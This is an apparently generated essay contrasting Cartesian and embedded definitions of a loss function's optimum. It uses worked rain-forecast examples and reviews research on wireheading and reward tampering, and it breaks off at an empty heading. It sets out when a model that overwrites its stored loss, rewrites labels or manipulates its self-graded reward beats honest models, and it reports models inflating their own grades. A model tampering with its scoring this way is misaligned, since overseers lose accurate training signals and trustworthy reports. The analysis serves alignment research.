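# Cartesian and embedded definitions of the optimum of a loss function

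## A loss function on paper and in a computer

A loss function assigns a number to a machine-learning model's output, with a lower number meaning a better output. *What is a Loss Function?*, an explainer from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), defines it as a measure of how wrong a model's predictions are compared with the correct values. Most modern AI systems learn by using a loss function. A program computes the loss, adjusts the model slightly in the direction that would have lowered it, and repeats these steps, often millions of times.

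People use "the loss" to mean either a formula, which a mathematician can write down and prove theorems about, or the number in a particular computer's memory when it runs that formula. The two usually agree, so people rarely need to say which they mean. But when the model can affect the computer, the number in memory can differ from the value given by the formula, and then which model is the best possible one for this loss depends on which meaning is used.

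Here, a model is the system that training produces. On paper it is a map M that takes an input x to an output M(x). In a computer it is a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights, plus the code that applies them. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions, researchers call the model a policy and usually work with a reward instead of a loss. A reward is the negative of a loss, so higher is better, and an argument about one carries over to the other with the sign changed.

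### One training step

MNIST is the standard practice dataset for models that read handwritten digits. It consists of grayscale images, 28 pixels by 28, each with a label. The label is the correct answer that the training program compares with the model's output. Given an image labeled 7, the model outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Cross-entropy, a common loss function for such tasks, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct digit. If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39. At 0.9 the loss is about 0.11, and at 1 it is zero, the lowest possible value.

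The computer stores that number and then changes the weights. Raschka, in *A typical training loop in PyTorch*, writes out the whole step in a few lines of code for PyTorch, a software library for training neural networks. For each batch of inputs, the code runs the model, passes the outputs and the labels to the loss function, and stores the result in a variable called `loss`. It then calls three commands, which PyTorch's own tutorial explains. `zero_grad` clears the gradients from the previous step, which would otherwise add up. `backward` works back from the loss to compute and store a gradient for every weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. `step` then moves each weight in the opposite direction to its gradient. In the simplest version of the method, with Raschka's learning rate of 0.01, a weight with a gradient of 2 goes down by 0.02.

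*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, an online essay about models that predict, sorts cases by where the correct answer comes from. Code can check whether a chess-playing model won its game. The answer can come from later events, as when a model predicts what a camera will record. People can label examples in a controlled setting. A model can also be trained on a large amount of existing text without any labelling, as the language model GPT-3 was, with the next piece of text serving as the answer.

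The same essay makes a point that matters for any talk of a "best" model: a loss function alone does not settle what the best performance is. One also needs the data on which to evaluate it. Write D for the data, a collection of pairs (x, y) of inputs and labels, and ℓ for the loss on a single pair. The loss of the whole model is then

L(M) = the average of ℓ(M(x), y) over all pairs (x, y) in D.

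The optimum is the lowest value of L over the allowed models. Any model that reaches it is an optimal model, and there may be several. The allowed models could be every function from images to probabilities, or only those that a network of a certain size can express, and the optimum may depend on which set is used.

### Mathematical loss and physical loss

Two things in the training step have a claim to the name "loss": the function ℓ, and whatever sits in the variable `loss` once the machine has done its work. TurnTrout, in *four usages of loss in ai*, keeps them strictly apart. (TurnTrout is the pen name of Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher.)

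TurnTrout's mathematical loss is an idealisation. For the digit task it is a pair (D, ℓ), where D contains every MNIST image with its label, each image is a point in a space of 28 × 28 real numbers, and ℓ is cross-entropy. This pair has no location or date, and nobody can overwrite it. The physical loss is the series of computations that a machine carries out during training, such as those that follow from the line of code that creates PyTorch's cross-entropy object. TurnTrout illustrates the mathematical loss with the sentence "The loss function is a smooth function of the prediction distribution" and the physical loss with "The loss function updated my network". The second sentence must refer to the physical loss because a formula cannot update a network.

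His other two usages are looser. People speak of a loss function that represents a goal, such as writing good novels, and of an agent that wants to minimise its loss. He would drop the first usage, and he thinks the second always requires asking what the agent cares about. An agent that "wants low loss" might care about a low value in the register, the small store in the processor that holds the number, or about making predictions that match the labels. These are different goals, although they coincide in ordinary training.

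The computed loss is the value that the training computer actually stores and reads, whatever caused it. This physical value has many more causes than the mathematical loss. A label is a file on a disk, the loss function is a program, and the result is a pattern of charge in a chip. A fault or an intruder at any of these points can change the value.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an accident in which the computed reward differed from the intended one. The researchers were training language models on a reward derived from people's ratings of the text. While reorganising their code, they introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty that kept the model close to natural language, and the two errors together left the model fluent. The researchers had told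 their human labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. Because low ratings now counted as high reward, the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, whatever opening it was given. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem when it had finished.

So training optimized the number the machine computed, not the reward the researchers intended. Tampering means changing the process that produces the score instead of doing the task better. The model did not tamper here, because the engineers caused the error and the model only wrote text. The mathematical description is also easy to correct, since the machine was computing minus the intended reward, which is a well-defined function, and the model was doing well on it. The puzzle about the best model therefore arises only if the model itself can cause a mismatch between formula and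 machine, by some route other than the quality of its answers.

### An agent outside its world and an agent inside it

The terms for this further difference come from theoretical work on agents, which are systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Demski and Garrabrant (2018) introduced Alexei, a character playing a video game, in *Embedded Agents*, the first part of an illustrated series. Their fuller treatment, *Embedded Agency* (2019), explains the advantages of his position. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. The game is a function that takes a sequence of button presses and returns a sequence of pixels. He can hold the entire game in his head, and because he is not in it, he never has to think about himself and no move in the game can damage his brain.

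Emmy, the other character, lives in the real world. She is part of the environment she is trying to improve and is made of the same material as the rest of it. Demski and Garrabrant list four consequences: she has no well-defined input and output channels; she is smaller than her environment, so she cannot carry a complete model of it; she can reason about herself and improve herself; and her parts are similar to the parts of everything around her. For loss functions, the lack of well-defined channels and the shared material matter most. A model that runs on a computer has an official output, but running it also uses memory and electricity, takes time and gives off heat. Any way that running the model affects the world other than through its official output is a side channel.

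*Embedded Agency* calls agents in Alexei's position "dualistic". Others say "Cartesian", after René Descartes, who held that the mind is a different kind of thing from the matter it interacts with. Garriga Alonso (2019), in a Cambridge talk also titled *Embedded Agency*, treats the two words as equivalent, and the usage has lasted. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner, a "Cartesian dualist". AIXI weighs every computable environment it might be in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward, a task too large for any real computer. Its actions respond to what it observes, but nothing in the environment can overwrite the policy that chooses them. Wyeth and Hutter also use the video game comparison.

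Separating an agent from its environment, as the Cartesian picture does, doesn't stop the agent from tampering with its reward. AIXI is Cartesian, but its reward arrives from the environment, which its actions can change. If its programmers reward it by pressing a button, *Embedded Agency* explains, AIXI will work on getting control of the button, because that yields more reward than finding out what the programmers want. Researchers call this wireheading. The Cartesian reading of a loss function therefore needs a stronger condition, that the loss is a mathematical function of the model's outputs and the model can affect nothing else that enters it. In the digit example, the labels and the formula have to stay the same whatever the model does.

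On the embedded reading, the loss is the number that physical hardware produces, in a world that the model is part of and can affect. This reading is harder to make precise, and theorists have no settled account of how Emmy ought to reason. Wyeth and Hutter review several attempts. The most thorough, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, treats the agent as just some bits on the tape of the machine that computes its universe. Wyeth and Hutter think it captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is useful as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Even "best" is hard to define for Emmy, because the one action she takes is just another fact about her world, and it is unclear what it would mean for it to be better than the actions she did not take.

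Ranking models by their loss doesn't require solving all of these problems. Demski and Garrabrant observe that considering different agents in the same problem already means dividing the universe into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent goes. Emmy can't easily make this division for herself, but an engineer comparing models can. The engineer loads a model into the computer, lets everything run, reads the number at the end, and repeats this with another model. This gives every model a computed loss, or an average one if chance plays a part, so "optimum" can be defined as a model with the lowest loss.

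### Alignment, and the puzzle

One way to judge a training objective is to ask what the best model would do. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) splits the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the right goals in two. An objective is outer aligned if doing well on it is compatible with what people want. A trained model is inner aligned if it pursues the objective it was trained on, rather than another that scored equally well in training. In the paper's example of an inner failure, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where all the doors are red may learn to reach red things instead. Hubinger later put the outer question more plainly in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020): if we got a model that was trying to optimise the loss, would we like that model? TurnTrout thinks that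 calling a loss "aligned" at all invites confusion. But anyone who asks Hubinger's question has to know whether the model is optimising the loss on paper or the one in the computer.

Suppose that whenever a digit classifier runs, it overwrites the loss stored in the computer's memory with the lowest possible value, and that it labels every image a seven with complete certainty. A small image classifier cannot do this, but a system that can run code on the machine that scores it might be able to.

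On paper, this model's cross-entropy loss is infinite, because it puts zero probability on the correct digit for every image that isn't a seven. It is right only about the sevens, roughly a tenth of the images. A constant answer that puts probability 0.1 on each digit would have a loss of about 2.30 on every image, which is finite but still far worse than that of a model that has learned to read digits. In the computer, the same model has the lowest loss the machine can record, so no model that reads the digits can score lower. Its answers no longer affect the recorded loss, so it can give any answer, and a constant one is the simplest to produce.

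Both definitions use the same images, labels and formula, but "overwrite the loss, then output a constant" can be optimal only under the embedded one. The difference must come from whether, and where, the act of overwriting enters the calculation of L(M).

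## The best model when the loss is a function of outputs

On the Cartesian reading, L(M) is the average loss over a dataset D. More generally, one can replace D with a probability distribution P, which gives the probability of every possible pair of input x and label y. The expected loss of a model M is then

L(M) = the sum, over all x and y, of P(x) × P(y | x) × ℓ(M(x), y).

Here P(x) is how often input x comes up, and P(y | x) is how often the label is y when the input is x. Statisticians call the expected loss the risk. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) uses "Bayes risk" for the lowest risk that any model in a given family can achieve. An optimal model, or minimiser of the expected loss, achieves the Bayes risk.

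### A worked example

Suppose a model forecasts rain, and its only input is whether the morning is cloudy or clear. Half of all mornings are cloudy. It rains after 80% of cloudy mornings and 30% of clear ones. The label is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and the model outputs a probability q of rain. The loss is log loss, which is cross-entropy with two possible answers. It equals −ln q if it rains and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, measured in nats.

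On cloudy mornings the expected loss is

−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is −0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.8. The curve rises on both sides of that point, so 0.8 is the best forecast, with a loss of about 0.500 nats. The same calculation for clear mornings gives a best forecast of 0.3, with a loss of about 0.611 nats. The average loss is about 0.556 nats. No forecaster with only this input can do better, because knowing that the morning is cloudy doesn't determine whether it will rain.

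If a model ignores the sky and always outputs the same number, the best number is 0.55, because it rains after 55% of all mornings. The expected loss is then about 0.688 nats, barely lower than the 0.693 from always outputting 0.5. This constant is not optimal, since its expected loss is about 0.133 nats higher than that of the forecaster that uses the sky. An overconfident model that outputs 0.99 on cloudy mornings and 0.01 on clear ones has an even higher expected loss, about 1.159 nats.

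The same result holds for any number of inputs and labels. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) gives the general formula, which splits the expected log loss into two terms. The first is the average entropy of the label, the uncertainty that remains once the input is known. It is 0.556 in the example and does not depend on the model. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, is zero only when the two agree, and is the extra 0.133 for the constant forecaster. A loss whose only minimiser is the true probabilities is called strictly proper.

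*Prediction with Missing Data* notes that this requires the family of allowed models to include the true probabilities. If the only allowed models were constants, 0.55 would be optimal. When every function is allowed, a constant can be optimal for log loss only if the input carries no information about the label, as would happen if it rained after 55% of cloudy mornings and 55% of clear ones. The constant would then be the best forecast even without tampering.

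### Why overwriting gains nothing

Suppose someone adds a few lines to the forecasting program so that it also sets the stored loss to zero every time it runs. In the formula for the expected loss, ℓ takes an output and a label, and P fixes how often each input and label occur. The formula has no term for the contents of memory, the state of the disk, the power the processor draws or any other side effect of running the program.

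Let M be the original program and M′ the program with the extra lines. Since M′(x) = M(x) for every input x, substituting one for the other in the formula gives L(M′) = L(M).

| Forecast if cloudy | Forecast if clear | What else running the model does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Nothing | 0.556 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Sets the stored loss to zero | 0.556 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | Nothing | 0.688 |
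| 0.55 | 0.55 | Sets the stored loss to zero | 0.688 |

Changing the labels doesn't help either. Suppose the program rewrites the weather records to show rain every day, and then always forecasts rain with complete certainty. The loss computed from those records will be zero. But the y in the formula comes from P, which doesn't depend on the records. Under P, 45% of days are still dry, and forecasting rain with certainty has infinite loss on those days.

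On the Cartesian reading, a model's loss doesn't change if it tampers with its computer, so an optimal model may or may not do so. The first two rows of the table therefore tie. A model that forecasts perfectly and also erases a hard drive ties with them too, which is awkward for any definition of alignment that requires every optimal model to be well behaved.

The tie depends on the loss being a function of outputs alone, which is not quite true of many real training objectives. Engineers often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages a network from fitting accidents of its training data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) found that when a large language model learns from a small amount of text, the best weight decay is about 30 times the usual setting. With such a penalty, two networks that give identical outputs can have different scores.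 If overwriting the loss takes larger weights, the network that does it will score slightly worse. A limit on the size of the network could have a similar effect, because the part that does the overwriting can't be used for forecasting. But these measures put tampering at a disadvantage only if it requires larger weights or more of the network. If the network that tampered had smaller weights, it would score better than the one that didn't.

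### The training data as the distribution

The example stipulated P, but for a real task somebody has to choose it, and the choice is harder than it looks from the formula. The choice affects which outputs are best. It doesn't affect the argument about overwriting, which works for any P that stays fixed while the models vary.

The best forecasts depend directly on the probabilities of the labels. If it rained after only 60% of cloudy mornings, the best forecast for a cloudy morning would be 0.6. If instead nine mornings in ten were cloudy, the best forecasts would still be 0.8 and 0.3, since a model that can treat each input separately has no trade-off to make, but the best constant forecast would move from 0.55 to 0.75. Real networks are somewhere in between. They cannot treat every possible input separately, so they give up some accuracy on rare inputs to do better on common ones. An input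 with probability zero does not constrain the model at all, so if P contains no foggy mornings, a model can forecast anything on a foggy morning and still be optimal.

If we make the obvious choice for P, the training data with each example counted equally, the best model can do badly on new data. Suppose the dataset has two mornings, a cloudy one when it rained and a clear one when it didn't. The best model for this dataset gives rain a probability of 1 when it's cloudy and 0 when it's clear. It has zero loss on the dataset but infinite expected loss on the weather.

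Something similar holds for language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, applies the split into entropy and divergence to the text in the dataset. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities after each context equal the frequencies of the tokens that followed it in the data. In his example, "She is excellent at her role as a" may be followed by "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother", and the optimal model matches the frequency of each. But most long passages occur only once, so the token that followed has a frequency of 1 and every other token has 0. The optimal model therefore continues such a passage exactly as the training text does.

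Language models usually turn their internal scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which never gives exactly zero. A network with finite weights therefore can't match a frequency of zero, and its loss stays above the lower bound. Thrampoulidis shows, for a simple class of models and under certain conditions on the data, that the loss can get arbitrarily close to the bound as the weights grow without limit. No network in such a class is optimal, because another always has a lower loss.

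In image generation, the best model for the dataset is not the one people want. Diffusion models learn to make pictures by removing noise that the training program has added to existing ones. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, explain that a model at the exact minimum of the loss for this task would produce near-copies of its training images. Working models produce new pictures because training stops long before that point. The training time needed before copying begins grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, and nobody trains on large datasets long enough to reach it. In an experiment in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), a model trained on 32,768 images had about the same loss on new images as on its training images even after 11 million steps.

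Language models can be trained too long on the same data. Kim and colleagues trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens of web text and measured the loss on held-out text. The loss fell at first, then rose after enough passes. When people talk about the best language model, they presumably mean the best on text like the held-out text. Defining that model requires a distribution that extends beyond the dataset.

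### Is there a true distribution?

Textbooks assume that the data are a sample from a true distribution, which can't be observed but can be learned. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, argue that no such distribution exists. They consider a bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default. Among millions of past and future borrowers, perhaps only three have a certain combination of very high income and other favourable attributes, and two of those three happen to default. It would be odd to call two-thirds the true probability of default for such people, and odder to refuse them loans because of it. One more such borrower would change the figure a lot, and so could counting borrowers over twenty years instead of ten.

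Höltgen and Williamson propose that researchers talk about particular finite populations instead of true distributions, and they prove a version of a standard learning result that doesn't need an underlying distribution. Even for gambling devices and random number generators, they accept the assumption of a true distribution only as a useful idealisation. In the current version of the paper, *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2026), they add that talking about true distributions does harm in social settings.

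One can reject their metaphysics and still accept the practical point. The definition of an optimal model works with any P, true or not. But if P isn't a fact of nature, then whoever calls a model optimal has chosen a population and a period, and a different choice could have made a different model optimal.

GPT-3 is a good test case, because its training was simple and it is still hard to state the objective in full. There are at least four candidates:

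- to predict the next word;
- to predict the next word on the assumption that the text is ordinary internet writing from 2019;
- to predict the next word of a passage picked at random from the training dataset, with the weights that the researchers gave to its various parts;
- to do the same for only those passages that the training run actually used, weighted by how often it used them.

The first is incomplete because it doesn't specify which texts count or how much each one counts. The last two are closest to what the training program did. But under them, a prompt that isn't in the data has no correct continuation, so there is no fact about how well GPT-3 performs on it. Inner alignment failures show up on new inputs, where the model does badly by the standard of its training objective. If the objective gives no standard for new inputs, these failures are, oddly, impossible by definition.

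Some people accept this, holding that no training signal exists for text the model never trained on and that one can only ask what the signal would have been. Another response is to accept several reasonable readings of the objective and ask whether a model pursues any of them. That may be enough for concerns about inner alignment, since a model that pursues none of them is a problem on every reading. It helps less in deciding which model is best, because the answer depends on the reading.

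### Four sources of correct answers

Lukas Finnveden says in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* that how hard it is to define the best performance depends on where the correct answers come from. He considers optimal performance unambiguous when code checks the answer, as in chess. That is nearly right, but in a drawn position the move with the best chance of winning can depend on the opponent.

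When a model predicts something that will later be observed, such as what a camera will record, every prediction eventually gets a score, so one can define the best model as the one with the best scores. This is harder if the prediction affects what the camera records. One also has to decide whether an optimal model always predicts what actually happens or gives the best probabilities given a certain amount of uncertainty. Finnveden doesn't think this choice matters much. In the rain example, the first kind of model has a loss of zero and the second has a loss of 0.556.

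When people provide the labels, they usually stop once training is over. For example, nobody labels the digits that a classifier reads for a bank. Finnveden would define the best output in these cases by what the labeller would have answered if shown the input. Because people are not perfectly consistent, this answer is a probability distribution over labels. The definition relies on a hypothetical, but a modest one in which only the picture in front of the labeller changes.

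This no longer works with a large body of existing text, because there is no labeller to show a prompt such as "Hi I'm Lukas and…". Keeping the world fixed and changing only the input would mean predicting what a random person would write next on discovering that they had just typed those words, which is a very strange thing to predict. GPT-3 instead has to infer what sort of person writes such a sentence, and where, and then continue as that person would. In Judea Pearl's notation, the labeller's case calls for p(y | do(x)), the probability of y when someone sets the input to x, while the text case calls for p(y | x), the probability of y when one comes across x. The latter requires a distribution over all possible texts, but the internet contains only a tiny fraction of the prompts a user could type.

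Finnveden considers three ways to extend the data to such a distribution. One is to update a universal prior on the training text. A universal prior gives some probability to every computer program that could have produced the data, and more to shorter programs. He rejects this option because of an argument that such priors are "malign", meaning that some of the programs may contain agents who predict the training text correctly to gain influence over later predictions. If the updated prior were the standard of correctness, almost no objective would count as outer aligned, and the definition would be useless.

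One could also define the right continuation as the one people would arrive at if they became extremely good at predicting the training text. But the definition is meant to apply to models far beyond human ability, and Finnveden thinks people would have to solve many alignment problems before they could be confident in such a standard.

His own suggestion relies on quantum physics. It starts from a moment in the past, such as the formation of the Earth or the beginning of the internet, and considers every way that history could have gone from there, with quantum events as the only source of chance. Each history is weighted by its quantum-mechanical probability. The suggestion then keeps only the histories in which, in 2020, somebody trained a model with GPT-3's architecture on exactly GPT-3's data. In most of these, the researchers will also have held back some text from training. The best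 model is the one that best predicts this text, on average across these histories. Because the training data contain so much detail about our world, the remaining histories should all be much like ours, with minor differences that provide the variety a distribution needs.

Finnveden calls the idea contrived and sees a possible flaw in how it handles prompts that would almost never occur in text from 2020, such as one containing the factors of a huge number that nobody had managed to factor. For such a prompt, the definition might base the answer on a few very peculiar histories. A commenter on the essay argues that prediction is not a well-defined optimisation problem until someone specifies a prior, and that making the quantum version exact would require a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists don't have. Of the three proposals, the commenter considers only the one based on human judgement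 feasible.

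## The best model when the loss is a number a computer produces

The Cartesian definition needs a distribution P that somebody has to choose. The embedded definition starts from an actual computer, on which an engineer runs each model M and reads a number from memory. W(M) is the course of events that follows from running M, including the forecasts, the labels, the contents of memory and anything else the program affects. C(W(M)) is the number the engineer then reads. Because readings can vary by chance, the embedded optimum is the lowest expected value of C(W(M)) over the allowed models.

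Adding lines that set the stored loss to zero left L(M) unchanged. But those lines do change W(M), because they change the number in memory, so the two programs no longer have to tie.

If a model affects only its own output and the hardware works, the expected reading is L(M) for whatever data the computer actually receives. The equivalent assumption in reinforcement learning is that the reward an agent observes always matches the true reward. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this the "secure feedback assumption" in *REALab*, and they built a simulated 3D world, also called REALab, to study agents for which it fails.

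Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe the failure with a function d. A judge looks at the state of the world and issues an inner reward, and the agent receives d of that reward. Normally d returns the inner reward unchanged, but d depends on the state of the world, which the agent can affect. Suppose a chess-playing agent gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it alters its sensor to always report 1, which makes d the constant function 1. An agent that maximises the expected observed reward will prefer altering the sensor to playing any game it might lose.

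### When overwriting wins

Call a model honest if it leaves the scoring process alone, and let h be the lowest expected reading that any honest model can achieve. In the rain example h is 0.556 nats, which comes from forecasting 0.8 on cloudy mornings and 0.3 on clear ones. Now take a model that writes some number v over the stored loss every time it runs. It beats every honest model under three conditions:

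- The allowed models include it, and running it really does cause the change. A program without access to that part of memory fails here.
- The engineer reads the changed value. If the scoring program writes the true loss back before anyone looks, or keeps the score on another machine, the overwrite achieves nothing.
- The number v is lower than h.

If the model causes the change and the engineer reads the result, the model's expected reading is v. Every honest model has an expected reading of at least h, so no honest model is optimal when v is lower than h. For example, overwriting the loss with 0 gives a lower reading than 0.556.

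The condition about reading is easy to overlook, because a training computer holds several numbers that somebody might call the loss. When PyTorch trains a model on cross-entropy, `backward` computes the gradients from intermediate results saved while the model ran, not from the number stored in `loss`. A model that overwrote only that number would have a perfect training log, so it would be the best model for an engineer who picks models by their logs, but its weight updates would be exactly the same. In reinforcement learning, the reward is usually a factor in the update, so overwriting it also changes what the system learns.

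Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a version of this result for agents that act repeatedly. In their setting, rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent can always manipulate the measurement and get a reward of 1, while working on the task yields on average at most some number r below 1. An agent that manipulates at every step therefore gets the highest possible total. An agent that works on the task for even one step gets at least 1 − r less on average for that step, and it can't make up the difference later because no reward exceeds 1. So manipulation is optimal at every step, however small 1 − r is and however much weight the agent gives to future rewards.

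### Why the output can be a constant

If the overwrite is certain to work, the forecasts no longer affect the reading.

| Forecast if cloudy | Forecast if clear | Overwrites the loss with 0 | Expected loss on paper | Expected reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | No | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.556 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | Yes | 0.688 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | Yes | Infinite | 0 |

All the models that overwrite the loss get the same recorded value, including the one that never forecasts rain. A model that overwrote the loss and then output random numbers would tie with them too, so "overwrite the loss, then output a constant" is only one of many optimal models. A constant is the simplest output to produce, but simplicity is not part of the definition of the optimum. Something else has to break the tie, such as a penalty on large weights or a limit on the size of the network. A network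 of limited size has more capacity for overwriting the loss if it uses none to forecast the weather.

The tie also depends on the overwrite setting the loss to a fixed number. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies a milder kind of tampering, in which the agent can press a button that adds something to its score. Standard reinforcement learning then maximises the true score plus the expected addition. Suppose the forecasting program can't replace the stored loss but can subtract 10 from it. The best model subtracts 10 and still forecasts as well as it can, giving 0.8 and 0.3, for an expected reading of −9.444. The constant forecaster that subtracts 10 has a higher expected reading, −9.312.

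This combination fails if the model has to choose between the button and the task. Uesato and colleagues point out that the optimal policy can be very poor at the task when the button adds much more to the score than the task can. They also note that if the tampering replaces every score with the same constant, the learner gets no information about which actions people approve of.

Experiments by Africa and Ting show how different the tied models can be. They trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own answers, and used only the grade, not the answer itself, to set the reward. On one-sentence summaries of news articles, Llama-3.1-8B reached a reward of about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when the reward came from outside the model. Mistral-7B also inflated its grades but still got 75% of single-digit sums right, and both behaviours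 are compatible with the maximum reward.

No model in this experiment overwrote anything in memory, though. The grade was part of the model's official output, so the reward was a function of outputs, and giving itself full marks was also optimal under the Cartesian definition. The experiment reproduces the tie through a badly chosen reward.

### When the overwrite might fail

Suppose now that the overwrite works with probability q, and that the true loss stays in memory when it fails. A model that tries the overwrite and always forecasts 0.55, the best constant, has an expected reading of

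q × 0 + (1 − q) × 0.688.

This is below 0.556 only if q is greater than 1 − 0.556/0.688, or about 0.19. If the overwrite works one time in ten, a model that attempts it instead of forecasting has a higher expected loss than one that only forecasts.

But a model may be able to try the overwrite without giving up forecasting. If it forecasts 0.8 and 0.3, and the attempt itself adds nothing to the reading, its expected reading is (1 − q) × 0.556, which is lower than 0.556 for any q above 0. It is also lower than the constant forecaster's reading for any q below 1, and the two are equal at q = 1. At q = 0.5, for example, the model's reading is 0.278 and the constant forecaster's is 0.344. A model that can do both should therefore keep forecasting properly unless the overwrite is certain to work. The threshold of 0.19 applies only when a model can't do both, perhaps because the network is too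 small to hold a forecaster and an overwriting routine.

Every attempt may also add some amount c to the expected reading, perhaps because engineers penalise the interference they detect. An attempt then lowers the expected reading overall only when q × 0.556 is greater than c. If an overwrite works one time in ten, any c above about 0.056 makes honest forecasting optimal again.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, quantifies the tradeoff for an agent that can tamper with only part of its reward. In a simple computer game, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It gets a reward for reaching the goal and a smaller one for relieving three artificial "needs" that grow over time. One extra action sets the needs to zero without doing anything useful, but the agent can't tamper with the reward for reaching the goal. The reward for relieving needs at each step equals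 the amount by which they fell, so its total over an episode can't exceed the starting level of need, 0.75.

Metoyer computed the best policy for a small version of the game. It uses the extra action once or twice, depending on how fast the needs grow, and still walks to the goal. Tampering gains it only 0.012 when the needs grow slowly and 0.048 when they grow faster. The best policy stops tampering if each use carries a penalty above 0.0114 in the slow case or 0.035 in the fast one. The agents that Metoyer trained with the free tampering action fell far short of the best policy and seldom reached the goal. Tampering is more damaging in the rain example because the overwrite replaces the whole score, so good forecasts can't improve it.

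An agent may also be unsure whether tampering is possible at all. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, including its reward. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r the average reward the agent expects if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it. The maximum reward is 1, so using the box is worth at least p, and leaving it alone is worth at most p × r + (1 − p). Using the box is better once p is greater than 1/(2 − r).

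The agent will use the box by the time p passes two-thirds if r is 0.5, or 0.91 if r is 0.9. These figures are much higher than 0.19 because the argument's assumptions favor the honest option: an honest agent gets perfect rewards wherever there is no box, and an agent that tries to use a box that isn't there gets nothing. The agent could therefore switch at a lower p. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) restates the argument and adds that the agent can bring p as close to 1 as it likes by exploring.

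### How low the reading can go

So far the overwriting model has written a zero, because zero is the lowest value log loss can take. But the lowest value the computer can store depends on the number format, not on the loss function. PyTorch normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which go down to about −3.4 × 10^38 and can also represent minus infinity. The 16-bit version goes down to −65,504, and an unsigned integer can't go below 0.

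If the number format allows negative values, a model that writes zero as its loss is not optimal, because one that writes −1 has a lower loss. A perfect weather forecaster isn't optimal either, even if the weather is predictable enough for the forecaster's loss to be exactly zero.

An overwrite can also be less reliable and still be worthwhile if it sets the loss to a lower number. If an overwrite sets the loss to v with probability q, the constant forecaster beats the honest one when q is greater than 0.1325/(0.688 − v), where 0.1325 is the extra loss from forecasting a constant. This threshold is 0.19 for v = 0, about 0.08 for v = −1, and about 4 in 10^40 for the lowest finite 32-bit number.

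If a model has any chance of overwriting the loss with minus infinity, its expected recorded loss is minus infinity. A model whose overwrite works once in a million runs therefore ties with one whose overwrite always works. The tie holds however bad the first model's forecasts are, even though the engineer will nearly always see its true loss. The only exception is when the forecasts risk a loss of plus infinity, which makes the expected value undefined. The embedded optimum is then no longer a useful way to rank models.

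An engineer could make the scoring program reject negative losses, which would restore zero as the lower bound. This works only if the allowed models can't alter the check.

### Gao's argument

The AI researcher Leo Gao makes this argument about reinforcement learning in general. A learning algorithm searches for policies that would have received a high reward. If everything runs on a computer in the same world as the policy, the policy might change the sensors, the reward function or the learning algorithm. Some possible policies bypass the reward function and set the register that holds its output to a large number. Others tamper with the sensors so that everything looks good. Gao concludes that the global optima of the reward function, over all policies, are policies like these. He also expects sufficiently powerful learning algorithms to find them, but that is a separate claim about training.

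It is hard to dispute that a physical machine computes the loss. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that a board game's score is an abstraction, but that some piece of hardware still has to compute it when it serves as a reward.

That some policies can tamper doesn't mean that they score higher than every honest policy. Gao considers all policies, so the tampering ones are included, and he refers to the register that feeds the learning algorithm, so the changed value gets read. He leaves implicit the assumption that the changed value is better than any honest policy could earn. The number format usually guarantees this, but if the reward has a maximum that an honest policy can reach, that policy is optimal too, and the optima don't consist only of tampering policies.

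Gao lists several ways a policy could get a high reward. It could change the world in the intended way, so that the reward function returns a high value. It could also replace the reward function with one that returns higher values, change the register that stores the result, or make a particular transistor in the processor misfire. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the target of tampering an "implemented reward function", which converts information about the state of the world into a number.

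A later note by Gao, *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, relates the list to the Cartesian picture. An agent can game a badly chosen reward or feed the reward function false inputs whether or not it is embedded. Changing the label instead of the score would count as feeding false inputs. Only an embedded agent can change the reward function itself, or the signal that goes from it to the learning algorithm. The method doesn't affect C(W(M)), so a model that rewrites the reward function ties with one that flips the transistor if the engineer ends up reading the same number.

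### Is there a reward channel at all?

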